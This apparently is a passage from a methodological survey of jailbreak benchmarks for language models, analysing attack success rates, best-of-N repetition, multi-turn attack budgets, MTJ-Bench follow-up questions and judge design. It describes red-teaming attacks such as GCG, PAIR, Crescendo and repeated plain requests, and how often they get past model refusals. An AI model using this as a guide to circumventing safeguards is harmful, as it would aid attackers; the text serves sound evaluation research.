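The conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. The Claude 3 Opus percentages are consistent with a total of just 12 successes, with five in one group and one in the other. Chance can also produce this kind of disagreement. If a request had a 50% chance of success in each format, it would succeed in at least one format 75% of the time and in exactly one 50% of the time, so two-thirds of the requests that succeeded would do so in only one format. The study also used scripts, so it tested the effect of dividing a message and did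 not test an attacker steering a conversation.

An average over many attacks can hide which ones benefit from extra turns. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that make payments, replayed attacks in single-turn and multi-turn form. In the category that relied on forged receipts, unpermitted transfers rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn replays to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn replays. In the largest category, they rose only from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666. A reader who saw only a single ratio for the whole test would think that extra turns help attackers in general, when nearly all the gain came from one technique.

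### What counts as a try

A limit of five turns can allow far more than five exchanges with the target. If the attacker may withdraw a refused message and reword it up to three times, each turn can take four exchanges, and five turns can take 20. With two restarts, the total rises to 60, though the final transcript still shows only five turns. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on interactions, which include every exchange with the target, even those the attacker discards.

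The effect of extra tries is easiest to calculate when they are independent, as when the attacker starts a fresh conversation each time. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$. One try fails with probability $1-p$, and $K$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

For $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one try, about 10% with ten, 60% with 90 and 98% with 392. The model is equally safe in all four cases, and the chance rises only because the attacker makes more tries.

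Huang and colleagues sampled 392 replies per goal, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, such as different temperatures. They sampled only one reply per goal for the rival attack, which had produced 500 candidate messages for each goal, of which they used only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count the rival as successful if any of 392 of its candidates worked.

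They also reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. The ASR for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the ASR for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed at high temperatures, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which is often enough over 49 tries.

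Two models with the same one-try ASR can carry very different risks from a persistent attacker. In an extreme case, one model always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80, while a second answers any request with probability 0.2 on each try. Both have an ASR of 20% with one try. With 49 tries, the first model's ASR is still 20%, but the second's is almost 100%.

### Goals with different chances

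Since goals differ in difficulty, the formula has to apply to each goal separately. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on goal $i$, the expected ASR over $N$ goals with $K$ tries each is

$$\text{ASR}(K) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

Putting the average chance into the simple formula gives an upper limit. The real figure is lower whenever the chance differs between goals. For the first model above, the formula would give almost 100%, while the real figure is 20%.

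Testing thousands of tries per goal is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate the attacker's success with many tries from results with few (*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*). They assume that the chances $p_i$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large $K$, the share of goals the attacker has not yet reached then shrinks in proportion to $K^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is estimated from the data. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, ten times as many tries leave about 40% of the previously unreached goals still unreached.

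For three attacks on two models, predicting the attack success rate with 1,000 tries from only 100 tries per goal gave an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Calculating it directly from each goal's observed success rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, because that method treats any goal without a success in 100 tries as impossible.

The method depends on the assumed distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to another attack and found that the attack succeeded on nearly every draw for some goals, but never in 100 draws for many others. A single beta distribution could not fit this pattern, even with a separate group of goals that had zero chance of success. An extrapolated ASR is therefore a forecast, and readers should be able to distinguish it from a measured one.

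The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes random changes to a request's letters had a lower one-try ASR than a trained attack, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper reversal on Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies per goal, against 32% for a fictional-scenario attack with one reply. When both had at most five replies, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

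### Tries within one conversation

Turns in a single conversation are not independent tries, because each reply becomes part of the history for the next. An early refusal may make later refusals more likely, and early cooperation may make them less likely. Testers have to measure how the attacker's success rate changes with the number of turns, because no formula gives it in advance.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, did this by scoring the same 945 conversations at several cutoffs.

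| Rounds counted | Opus | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.95% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 3.81% | 2.22% | 5.08% | 3.70% |
| 5 | 4.13% | 3.81% | 7.30% | 5.08% |
| 10 | 7.30% | 6.67% | 13.02% | 8.99% |
| 15 | 7.94% | 9.52% | 16.83% | 11.43% |

GPT-5.4's ASR is the same as or lower than Opus's up to ten rounds, but higher at 15. The gap at 15 rounds is small, with 30 successes against GPT-5.4 and 25 against Opus in 315 conversations each, but a benchmark that stopped at ten rounds would have ranked the two models in the opposite order.

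Scoring old conversations at an earlier cutoff avoids running new ones, but it does not reproduce a test with a lower round limit, because an attacker told there are only five rounds may make the harmful request sooner. *Adaptive Adversaries* also warns that using a different success check during the test could change when conversations stop and what feedback the attacker gets.

### Budgets and judges in MT-JailBench

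Zhang and colleagues measured how the budget affects five published multi-turn attacks, using 159 HarmBench goals and four target models. In the abundant setting, each attack used the configuration from its original paper, with up to 50 interactions per goal. In the limited setting, every attack had at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, and could not restart. The first table shows the share of goals each attack reached according to its own judge, with the abundant budget before the arrow and the limited budget after it.

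| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 79.3% | 24.1% → 24.8% | 72.3% → 73.0% | 61.0% → 57.9% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% → 80.5% | 81.1% → 45.9% | 97.5% → 84.3% | 83.7% → 62.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% → 30.8% | 35.2% → 15.1% | 59.8% → 23.9% | 52.2% → 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% → 79.3% | 71.1% → 65.4% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 93.1% → 88.7% |
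| XTeaming | 87.9% → 71.7% | 56.6% → 31.8% | 89.9% → 69.2% | 76.6% → 45.3% |

ActorBreaker on Llama 3 70B changed the most, falling 35.9 points, while Foot-in-the-Door did not change on the same model. ActorBreaker, XTeaming and Chain of Attack lost the most because they rely on restarting or backtracking when a conversation goes badly. Crescendo gained about 5 points on GPT-4o. A smaller budget should not help an attacker, so a gain of that size may be due to chance or to the new retry rules.

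Zhang and colleagues then counted a goal as reached only if three judges agreed. The second table shows the results for the same two budgets.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 64.8% → 67.3% | 19.0% → 18.3% | 64.8% → 63.5% | 52.8% → 45.9% |
| Chain of Attack | 49.1% → 44.7% | 20.8% → 11.3% | 44.0% → 40.3% | 41.5% → 34.6% |
| ActorBreaker | 43.4% → 19.5% | 25.8% → 10.7% | 37.1% → 17.6% | 29.6% → 18.9% |
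| Foot-in-the-Door | 17.6% → 17.6% | 12.0% → 7.6% | 23.3% → 28.9% | 25.2% → 22.6% |
| XTeaming | 72.6% → 59.8% | 37.7% → 25.2% | 79.3% → 59.1% | 59.5% → 39.0% |

With the abundant budget, requiring unanimous agreement lowered the ASR by anywhere from 5.1 points (Crescendo on GPT-5) to 69.2 points (Foot-in-the-Door on both GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B). This strict rule can reject real successes, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate, but the same rule applies to all five attacks.

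The measured effect of the budget also depends on the judge. When its budget shrank, Chain of Attack lost 35.2 points on GPT-5 as scored by its own judge, but only 9.5 as scored by three judges. Most of the goals it had gained from extra tries were therefore ones on which the judges disagreed. This is expected of an attack that keeps trying until its own judge marks a reply as a success, because each extra reply is another chance for that judge to make a mistake.

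Even with the same three judges, the attack that looks strongest depends on the budget. XTeaming had the highest ASR on all four models with the abundant budget, but Crescendo had the highest on three of the four with the limited budget. The choice of attack can also change how the models rank. With the same judges and the limited budget, Crescendo had an ASR of 67.3% on GPT-4o and 45.9% on Llama 3 8B, which makes GPT-4o look much less robust. Foot-in-the-Door makes GPT-4o look slightly more robust, with an ASR of 17.6% against 22.6% for Llama 3 8B, a difference of eight goals.

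### Extra turns or extra tries?

A multi-turn attack may succeed more often than a single-turn one because the earlier conversation makes the model more likely to comply, or because the attacker gets more replies to choose from. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for five-turn attacks and 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the difference to the way the attacker adapts to the replies. But if every goal had a 35% chance per try, five independent single-turn tries would succeed at least once $1 - 0.65^5 = 88\%$ of the time. This is an upper limit, and the actual rate might be much lower because some goals are harder than others. The two reported rates therefore can't establish whether conversation helps the attacker a lot or not at all.

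To separate the two explanations, testers need a resampling control. They send the plain request as many times as the multi-turn attacker may query the target, each time in a new conversation, with the same temperature and judge. If the multi-turn attack does no better than this control, its design adds nothing beyond repeated tries.

Repeating a request unchanged can be surprisingly effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% with a similar number of tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the 5-point gap is little evidence that the best method works better than repetition. Many of the requests were also not really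 harmful, which makes a model more likely to answer them.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, using 50 AdvBench requests from which earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates. With one reply per request, Llama 2 7B had an ASR of 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 replies, the ASR was 100% under a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model with detailed instructions. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated about 42%. Under the language-model judge, repeating the plain request 100 times beat all eight jailbreak methods in the study, the best of which reached 30% on the same model, though those methods were allowed only one to 25 replies.

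Both experiments used a model from 2023, and newer models may respond differently to repetition. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, 3 of 945 conversations succeeded in the first round. If each later round had the same chance of success, the ASR after 15 rounds would have been at most 4.7%, but it was 11.4%. This suggests that the later rounds did more than repeat the first. But with only three first-round successes, the true first-round rate could be as high as 0.9%, which would allow an ASR of about 13% after 15 rounds through repetition alone.

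The plain request controls for persistence, but an attack may also gain from better wording. A second control would give a single-message attack the same number of target replies as the multi-turn attack. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) does roughly this by adjusting its single-turn attacks to make about as many calls to the target as its five-turn ones. When *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to attack another, success on the hardest tasks peaked at 73.1% with a single turn and a larger token budget, and at 77.4% with up to three turns. To isolate the effect of the conversation history, a third control would take the message that finally worked and send it repeatedly without the earlier turns.

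In all these comparisons, the number of replies the judge sees matters as much as the number the attacker draws. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *SEMA-Auto* that counting a success at any of the first ten turns favours longer attacks. A fair control for such a score uses as many single-turn replies as the conversation has turns and counts a success in any of them.

### Reporting across attack settings

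Most attacks have settings of their own, such as the choice of template or the number of rounds, and papers often report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. The first, union coverage, is the share of goals reached under at least one of the settings. The second, the variant sensitivity measure, shows how far the best setting is from the average:

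$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works.

They tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench goals and up to three small open-weight models. One attack rewrites a request over several rounds, and the other teaches the model a code and sends the request in it. Union coverage was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the coverage of the best single setting. For instance, when the rewriting attack was used on Mistral 7B, the best setting reached 69% of the goals and the union of all settings reached 88%. For the coded attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 17% and 43%.

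Maple and colleagues interpret these gaps as evidence that different settings expose different weaknesses, but the union also gets more tries than any single setting. The 88% combines three templates with ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69%. If their successes had been independent, the union would have reached $1 - 0.47 \times 0.45 \times 0.31 = 93\%$, which is higher than the observed 88%. The gap could therefore come from repetition alone. Running the best template three times would test this, but that control is missing. For the coded attack, the union had 36 tries per goal and the best setting had one.

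The sensitivity measure (VSM) depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral 7B, the coded attack had a best ASR of 81% and a mean of 15.9%, which gives a VSM of 0.80. The attack never succeeded in 15 of the 36 settings. Excluding those settings would raise the mean to 27.3% and lower the VSM to 0.66, although the attack would be just as dangerous.

The proposal is still useful for a benchmark because listing every setting with its score shows readers where the headline figure came from. Maple and colleagues also point out that this takes little extra work, since researchers who report a best setting have usually run the others already.

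### What to publish about the budget

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends that testers choose their budgets before the test and report the ASR at each of them, so that nobody can pick a flattering point afterwards. Turns and repeated conversations need separate curves. *MJ* (2026) gives one for a single conversation of one to five turns and another for one to five conversations of up to five turns each. A benchmark should also publish:

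- the type of attacker, with the model version for a program, or the number of people and their time limit
- the maximum number of turns, retries per turn, restarts and separate conversations per goal
- the maximum and average number of target replies per goal, including those the attacker discarded
- the number of calls to the attacker and judge models, because equal numbers of target replies can hide very different amounts of computing
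- the rule for stopping a conversation, and whether the judge that stops it also decides the final score
- the target's temperature and other sampling settings
- every attack setting the testers tried, including those that failed
- the ASR of the plain request, with one try and with the attacker's full budget.

The most useful addition is the number of independent conversations about each goal and the number that succeeded. From these, anyone can work out the score for a smaller budget. If $c$ of $n$ conversations succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $K$ of them includes at least one success is

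$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{n}{K}.$$

If one of ten conversations succeeds for a goal, the estimated chance of at least one success in five tries is 50%. Averaging these estimates over all the goals gives a five-try score from a ten-try test, which readers can compare with another benchmark's five-try score if the goals, attacker and judge are the same.

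## Follow-up questions after a first success: MTJ-Bench

Extra tries also raise scores on benchmarks with a new harmful question on every turn. One of these is MTJ-Bench, a test of follow-up questions that Yang and colleagues built from HarmBench. They drafted it in June 2024 and presented it in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* in August 2025. It is a useful case because they published enough numbers to check it.

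### Two sets of follow-up questions

Every conversation in MTJ-Bench opens with one of 320 text goals from HarmBench, disguised or reworded by a single-message attack. The follow-up question in the second turn has no attack applied to it.

In the irrelevant set, the follow-up is unrelated to the opening request. For each of the 320 goals, Yang and colleagues sampled ten follow-ups from the same set of goals, which gives 3,200 second-turn questions. Each goal therefore appears once as an opening request and about ten times as a follow-up. The attacker asks the follow-up even if the first attack failed.

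In the relevant set, the follow-up asks for more about the model's last answer. Such questions are hard to write in advance because they depend on the reply. Yang and colleagues therefore sorted the goals by the kind of answer they call for: copyrighted text (80 goals), persuasive writing (78), step-by-step instructions (66), techniques (39), computer code (31) and offensive content (26). They then wrote 11 general follow-ups for each kind, such as a request for more detail on the second step of a plan. The attacker asks these only after a first success, since a refusal contains no answer to follow up on.

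General follow-up questions save a lot of work, but some of them don't ask for anything harmful. One of the copyright follow-ups asks how to avoid infringing copyright, and one of the step-by-step follow-ups asks how a budget cut would affect the first step. Under the judge's instructions, any answer to a copyright question is a violation, so a model could fail by explaining how to stay within the law.

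### What each score counts

The second-turn ASR has a different denominator in each set. For irrelevant follow-ups, it is the share of all 3,200 questions that got a harmful reply. For relevant follow-ups, it is the share of questions actually asked that got a harmful reply, so the denominator depends on how many first attacks succeeded against the model.

The ASR gain applies only to the irrelevant set. It counts the goals that failed as opening requests but succeeded at least once as follow-ups:

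$$\text{ASR gain} = \frac{\text{goals that failed in turn 1 and succeeded at least once in turn 2}}{320}.$$

Yang and colleagues call this a "free lunch", because the attacker gets these extra answers without running the attack again.

HarmBench's classifier judges the irrelevant follow-ups. It can't judge the relevant ones, which make sense only in context, so Anthropic's closed model Claude 3 Sonnet reads both turns and scores the second reply's harm from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as a success. Yang and colleagues checked this judge by scoring 100 examples from ten models by hand. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 for harmful versus harmless, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between the judge's and the human harm scores for successful replies was only 0.49. About ten examples per model are also too few to show whether the judge makes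 more mistakes on some models than on others.

### The results

The test covered 14 open-weight models and Claude 3 Sonnet, which also served as the judge. Yang and colleagues used four attacks for the first turn. GCG adds a computer-optimised string to the request, PAIR and TAP have a language model reword the request, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreak prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet and, in some cases, the larger open-weight models faced transfer attacks. The table gives averages over all 15 models.

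| First-turn attack | First-turn ASR | Irrelevant follow-up ASR | ASR gain | Relevant follow-up ASR | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 46.1% | 21.1% | 9.1% | 55.1% | 3.93 |
| PAIR | 37.7% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 56.1% | 3.86 |
| TAP | 43.4% | 21.2% | 9.9% | 52.9% | 3.82 |
| AutoDAN | 43.9% | 28.7% | 11.2% | 64.7% | 4.21 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Among the open-weight models, the ASR on irrelevant follow-ups ranged from 1.3% for Llama 2 13B to 71.9% for Zephyr 7B, and the ASR on relevant ones from 10.5% for Llama 2 13B to 93.0% for Mistral 7B. All four extremes came from AutoDAN. Claude 3 Sonnet scored between 2.6% and 11.3% on irrelevant follow-ups and between 10.0% and 17.7% on relevant ones.

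The harm scores average about 4 out of 5, but they include only successful replies, which by definition score at least 3. An average of 4 is therefore the middle of the possible range, and a model that gave one harmful reply and refused everything else could have the same score as a model that refused nothing.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are of little use for judging a current model. But anyone building a follow-up benchmark today still has to choose between the same kinds of score.

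### How much extra tries could explain

The ASR gain compares one attempt at each goal with about eleven. The attacker tries each goal once in the first turn, and the same goal comes up about ten more times in the second turn, each time in a different conversation. Some goals would succeed on one of those later tries even if the earlier conversation had no effect.

Suppose each follow-up has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is then $1 - 0.99^{10} = 9.6\%$, which is close to the reported average gains of 9% to 12%. The actual chance per try would have to be somewhat higher, because only goals that failed in the first turn can add to the gain. With GCG, those were 54% of the goals on average, so a gain of 9.1% would take a chance of about 1.8% per try. That is still low, and it doesn't require the first turn to have weakened the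 model.

The illustration shows only how large the effect of repetition could be, because real goals differ in difficulty. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of follow-ups per opening request from 10 to 200 on two models, the ASR gain almost doubled. If every goal had a 1% chance per try, the gain would have risen from 9.6% to 87%. Evidently some goals succeed quite easily as follow-ups, while many others hardly ever do. Yang and colleagues conclude from the increase that their main results are a lower bound on the gain. An increase is also what one would expect from giving an attacker twenty times as many tries.

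The baseline has another problem. The ASR gain counts goals on which the *attack* failed, but a model may refuse or misunderstand a disguised request that it would have answered if asked plainly. Zephyr 7B is an extreme case. Mazeika and colleagues found that it complied with 67.8% of the same 320 goals when asked directly, and in MTJ-Bench the GCG attack succeeded on 68.8%. Some of the 11.3% that Zephyr gained in the second turn probably came from goals that it would have answered at any time if asked plainly.

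### The fresh-conversation control

The resampling control repeats a plain request in new conversations, and testers can adapt it to follow-up questions. For MTJ-Bench's irrelevant set, they would send the same 3,200 questions without the first turn and calculate the ASR gain in the same way. Only the difference between the two gains is due to the conversation.

Yang and colleagues did not run this control, but Mazeika and colleagues had published an approximate substitute. Their results include plain requests for the 320 goals, each in a fresh conversation, on 13 of the 14 open-weight models, with an average ASR of 24.4%. For the same 13 models in MTJ-Bench, the average ASR on irrelevant follow-ups was 22.7% after GCG, 21.9% after PAIR, 22.7% after TAP and 32.2% after AutoDAN. With three of the four attacks, harmful questions succeeded no more often on average after an attack than in a new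 conversation. AutoDAN may be different because its opening messages are developed from general-purpose jailbreak prompts, which could still affect the model when the subject changes.

These averages combine conversations in which the first attack succeeded with conversations in which it failed. It is possible to separate them. Let $a$ be the first-turn ASR, $s$ the follow-up ASR after a successful attack and $f$ the follow-up ASR after a failed one. The overall follow-up ASR is then

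$$\text{ASR}_2 = a\,s + (1-a)\,f.$$

Yang and colleagues published every value in this equation except $s$. For Vicuna 7B after GCG, $a$ is 61.88%, $f$ is 7.21% and the overall ASR is 16.75%, so $s$ must be 22.6%. The next table gives $s$ for other models, calculated the same way, and adds the plain requests of Mazeika and colleagues for comparison.

| Model | After a failed GCG attack | Fresh conversation | After a successful GCG attack |
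|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.6% | 0.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 6.7% | 17.2% | 15.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.2% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 11.5% | 18.4% | 34.6% |
| Koala 7B | 13.1% | 38.1% | 44.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.5% | 45.9% | 53.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 24.8% | 67.8% | 85.3% |
| Average of 13 models | 9.4% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

The outcome of the first turn clearly matters. The models answered almost four times as many follow-up questions after a successful attack as after a failed one. The questions should be about equally hard in both groups, since Yang and colleagues chose them without regard to whether the attack had worked. This difference supports the paper's main claim better than the ASR gain does.

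But judging by the middle column, more than half of the gap between the outer columns comes from failed attacks, which seem to make models more careful. The rest comes from successful attacks making them more compliant. On Vicuna 7B and Qwen 14B, a successful attack gave no advantage over a new conversation. It did help on Llama 2 7B, which refused nearly every plain request but answered one follow-up in ten after a success. The comparison is rough, since the middle column comes from a separate study whose settings may have differed. A proper control would remove that doubt and would take only 3,200 single-turn replies per model.

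Relevant follow-ups need a different control. A question about "the second step" makes no sense in a new conversation, so the model would pass only because the context is missing. Testers would have to rewrite each question to stand alone. In the detective-novel example, "How did he get into the study?" would become "How did the murderer in this novel get into the locked study?" Comparing the two versions would show whether the model answers because it has already started to help or because it would have answered the detailed question anyway.

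For steering attacks, testers can replay the final messages without the earlier turns. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful attack conversations, removed the earliest user messages and resent the rest in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest run of final messages that the judge scored about the same as the original conversation. They tested two attacks, one against Llama 3.3 70B and the other against Llama 3.1 8B, with up to five turns for each of 200 goals.

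In successful two-turn conversations, the average share of messages needed was 0.73 with one attack and 0.68 with the other. The share is 0.5 if the last message alone is enough and 1 if both are needed, so the last message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases. In longer conversations, about half of the messages were enough on average.

As Wei and colleagues point out, the attacker may still have needed the earlier turns to work out what to ask at the end. The method probably also underestimates how many messages are necessary, because it takes the shortest replay that works, and a five-turn conversation allows up to five replays, any of which may succeed by luck. Repeating each replay several times, which Wei and colleagues suggest for future work, would reduce this bias.

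### Rates that count only first successes

The ASR on relevant follow-ups is a conditional rate, meaning that it covers only the conversations in which the first attack succeeded. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gives in to 5% of opening attacks and then answers 60% of the follow-ups, while model B gives in to 50% and then answers 40%. By the follow-up ASR, A looks less safe. To find the share of all possible follow-ups that get a harmful answer, one has to multiply the two rates:

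$$P(\text{both succeed}) = P(\text{first succeeds}) \times P(\text{follow-up succeeds} \mid \text{first succeeds}).$$

This gives $0.05 \times 0.60 = 3\%$ for A and $0.50 \times 0.40 = 20\%$ for B. An attacker who starts without a successful jailbreak gets almost seven times as many follow-up answers from B.

MTJ-Bench's own results contain a milder reversal. After GCG, Koala 7B answered 86.4% of the relevant follow-ups and Zephyr 7B only 77.2%. But the opening attack succeeded on 57.8% of goals against Koala and 68.8% against Zephyr, so the combined rates are 50.0% for Koala and 53.1% for Zephyr. The order also changes with PAIR and TAP.

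A conditional rate is the right measure for some purposes, such as when a company wants to know how much damage follows once its first line of defence has failed. It is a poor basis for ranking models, partly because each model's rate covers a different set of goals. A robust model may comply with only the mildest harmful requests, and the follow-ups to those may be mild as well.

The rate can also be based on very little data. AutoDAN's first-turn ASR against Claude 3 Sonnet was 0.31%, or one goal out of 320. The 10.0% follow-up ASR and the harm score of 4.0 for this combination therefore appear to come from a single harmful reply. The average over 15 models gives that 10.0% the same weight as Zephyr's 87.1%, which comes from follow-ups to about 240 goals.

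Other studies use conditional rates too. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) reports a second-turn ASR above 75% for every model it tested, counting only requests that had succeeded in the first turn. Without the first-turn rates, readers can't tell how often an attacker would succeed in both turns.

### From 3.75% to 78.32%

The paper's most striking numbers come from a test that used GCG for the opening attack and ran for up to five turns on two Llama 2 models.

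| Model | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.75% | 78.32% | 80.23% | 67.09% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.19% | 80.29% | 79.32% | 78.33% |

The second-turn and later figures probably have different denominators, so the apparent drop in resistance between the second and third turns may be misleading. The figures for turn 2 are identical to those for the irrelevant set, which count all 3,200 follow-ups. Yang and colleagues describe the later figures as the chance that a model keeps answering *once it has answered* the second-turn question. Llama 2 7B answered 3.75% of the 3,200 follow-ups, which is 120 conversations, and the 78.32% would apply only to those.

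On that reading, the share of all conversations with harmful answers in both turn 2 and turn 3 is $0.0375 \times 0.7832 = 2.9\%$. If each later rate likewise covers only conversations with harmful answers to every earlier follow-up, 1.6% of conversations get harmful answers to all four follow-ups, the same share as for Llama 2 13B. These unconditional rates would decline gradually, whereas the published rates jump by 75 percentage points between turns 2 and 3.

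It would still be worrying if a second harmful answer made a third much more likely, but the same figures could arise without any change in the model after the first turn. Suppose that after the opening attack, the model answers 78% of further questions in 5% of conversations and none in the other 95%. The ASR in turn 2 is then $0.05 \times 0.78 = 3.9\%$. The ASR in turn 3 is 78%, because it counts only conversations that succeeded in turn 2, and these all come from the 5%.

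Testers could distinguish the two explanations by taking the conversations that succeeded in turn 2, deleting that turn, and asking the third question right after the first. If the model still answers about 78% of the time, the second answer made no difference. If the rate falls sharply, each harmful answer makes the next one easier to get.

### Where the text, formulas and tables disagree

Some of this interpretation is needed because the paper is inconsistent. In the text, the ASR on relevant follow-ups is around 30% to 40% for all models and attacks, but in the table the averages run from 53% to 65% and the individual figures from 10% to 93%. The text also mentions seven styles of question but lists six. The caption of the five-turn table names the relevant set but calls the questions irrelevant.

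The number of relevant follow-ups is also uncertain. The paper reports 11 per goal, but one goal with 11 questions cannot produce the 10.0% reported for AutoDAN on Claude 3 Sonnet, since one harmful reply in 11 is 9.1% and one in ten is 10.0%. All the other relevant-set rates for Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 2 70B also fit ten questions per goal, so the results may leave out one of the published questions.

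The paper leaves two denominators unspecified. The formula for the ASR gain divides by an undefined quantity $F$, which must be the 320 goals, because nearly all the published gains correspond to whole numbers of goals out of 320 (2.81%, for instance, is nine goals). The paper also doesn't state the denominator of the success rate after a failed first attack. For AutoDAN on Claude 3 Sonnet, that rate is 2.57%, while the ASR over all irrelevant follow-ups is 2.56%. If the rate were also a share of all irrelevant follow-ups, it couldn't exceed the ASR, so its denominator must be only the follow-ups to failed attacks, as the calculation of $s$ above assumes.

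It is unclear which model judged the irrelevant follow-ups. According to the text, it was HarmBench's classifier, but the formulas for the second-turn ASR and the ASR gain use the symbol for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the formulas are right, the comparison with the plain requests of Mazeika and colleagues mixes two judges. Rerunning the original test can no longer settle this, because Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Claude 3 Sonnet as retired on 21 July 2025, shortly before the paper came out.

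## Judging one reply in its context

Yang and colleagues needed two judges for MTJ-Bench because a classifier that is given only one question and one reply can't interpret a follow-up such as "tell me more". Designers of multi-turn benchmarks have to decide which parts of the conversation to give the judge and what counts as a success.

### What the judge reads

A judge may need the earlier turns of a conversation to assess whether a reply is harmful. Suppose a model's whole reply is "Double the amount in the second step." This is baking advice if it follows a bread recipe, but if it follows instructions for something dangerous, it may be the correction that makes them work.

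| The judge reads | What it can tell about this reply | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | Almost nothing, since the reply names no subject | Missing harm that depends on earlier turns |
| The reply and the goal | What the attacker wants, but not what the second step is | Assuming that the reply serves the goal |
| The reply and the latest question | That the user wanted a larger batch, but not a batch of what | Missing a goal that the attacker spread over several turns |
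| The full history | What the second step is and what doubling the amount would do | Blaming the reply for earlier content |

Whether to give the judge the opening goal or the latest question depends on the test. In a steering attack, the last message may look innocent, so the judge needs the goal. For example, the question about which of the four suspects is in prison by the epilogue never mentions the murder. In a test of unrelated follow-ups, the judge needs the latest question, because even a full answer to it doesn't advance the opening goal.

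The attacker's wording can also interfere with a judge's verdict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes JailMeter, a method that extracts the evidence from a reply before judging it, so that the structure of the jailbreak prompt affects the verdict less. Truncating the reply causes a different problem. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the judge that decides whether a model refused reads at most the first 1,000 characters of the reply. It may therefore miss help that follows a long refusal.

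### Blame for earlier turns

Showing the judge the full history solves the problem of the second step but can cause a different mistake. Suppose the model gives dangerous instructions in turn three and refuses to continue in turn four. The judge may mark the refusal as harmful because of the earlier instructions.

The judge's instructions can make this more or less likely. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), the judge rates only the final reply but is told that a reply that seems benign alone may be harmful given the escalation. This warning helps with requests like "Double the amount in the second step", but it may also lead the judge to find harm where there is none. Yang and colleagues tell their judge to score only the second reply and to use the first turn only to understand the second. Their published prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the first reply "about bomb-making", a phrase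 apparently left over from one example. If the same text was used for every conversation, the judge saw a reference to bomb-making even when the conversation was about something unrelated, such as song lyrics.

This could affect measurements of how safety changes over a long conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), three open-weight models talked to copies of themselves that played a persistent attacker, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply. The share of safe replies fell from 85% to 100% in the first turn, depending on the model and the goal, to 38% to 61% in the sixth and 15% to 44% in the 51st. Salmani and Lewis warn that the increasingly adversarial context may influence a judge that scores the full conversation. If Llama Guard read all the earlier turns, some of the decline could come from the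 judge rather than the models. They mention a comparison with turn-by-turn scoring but give no figures.

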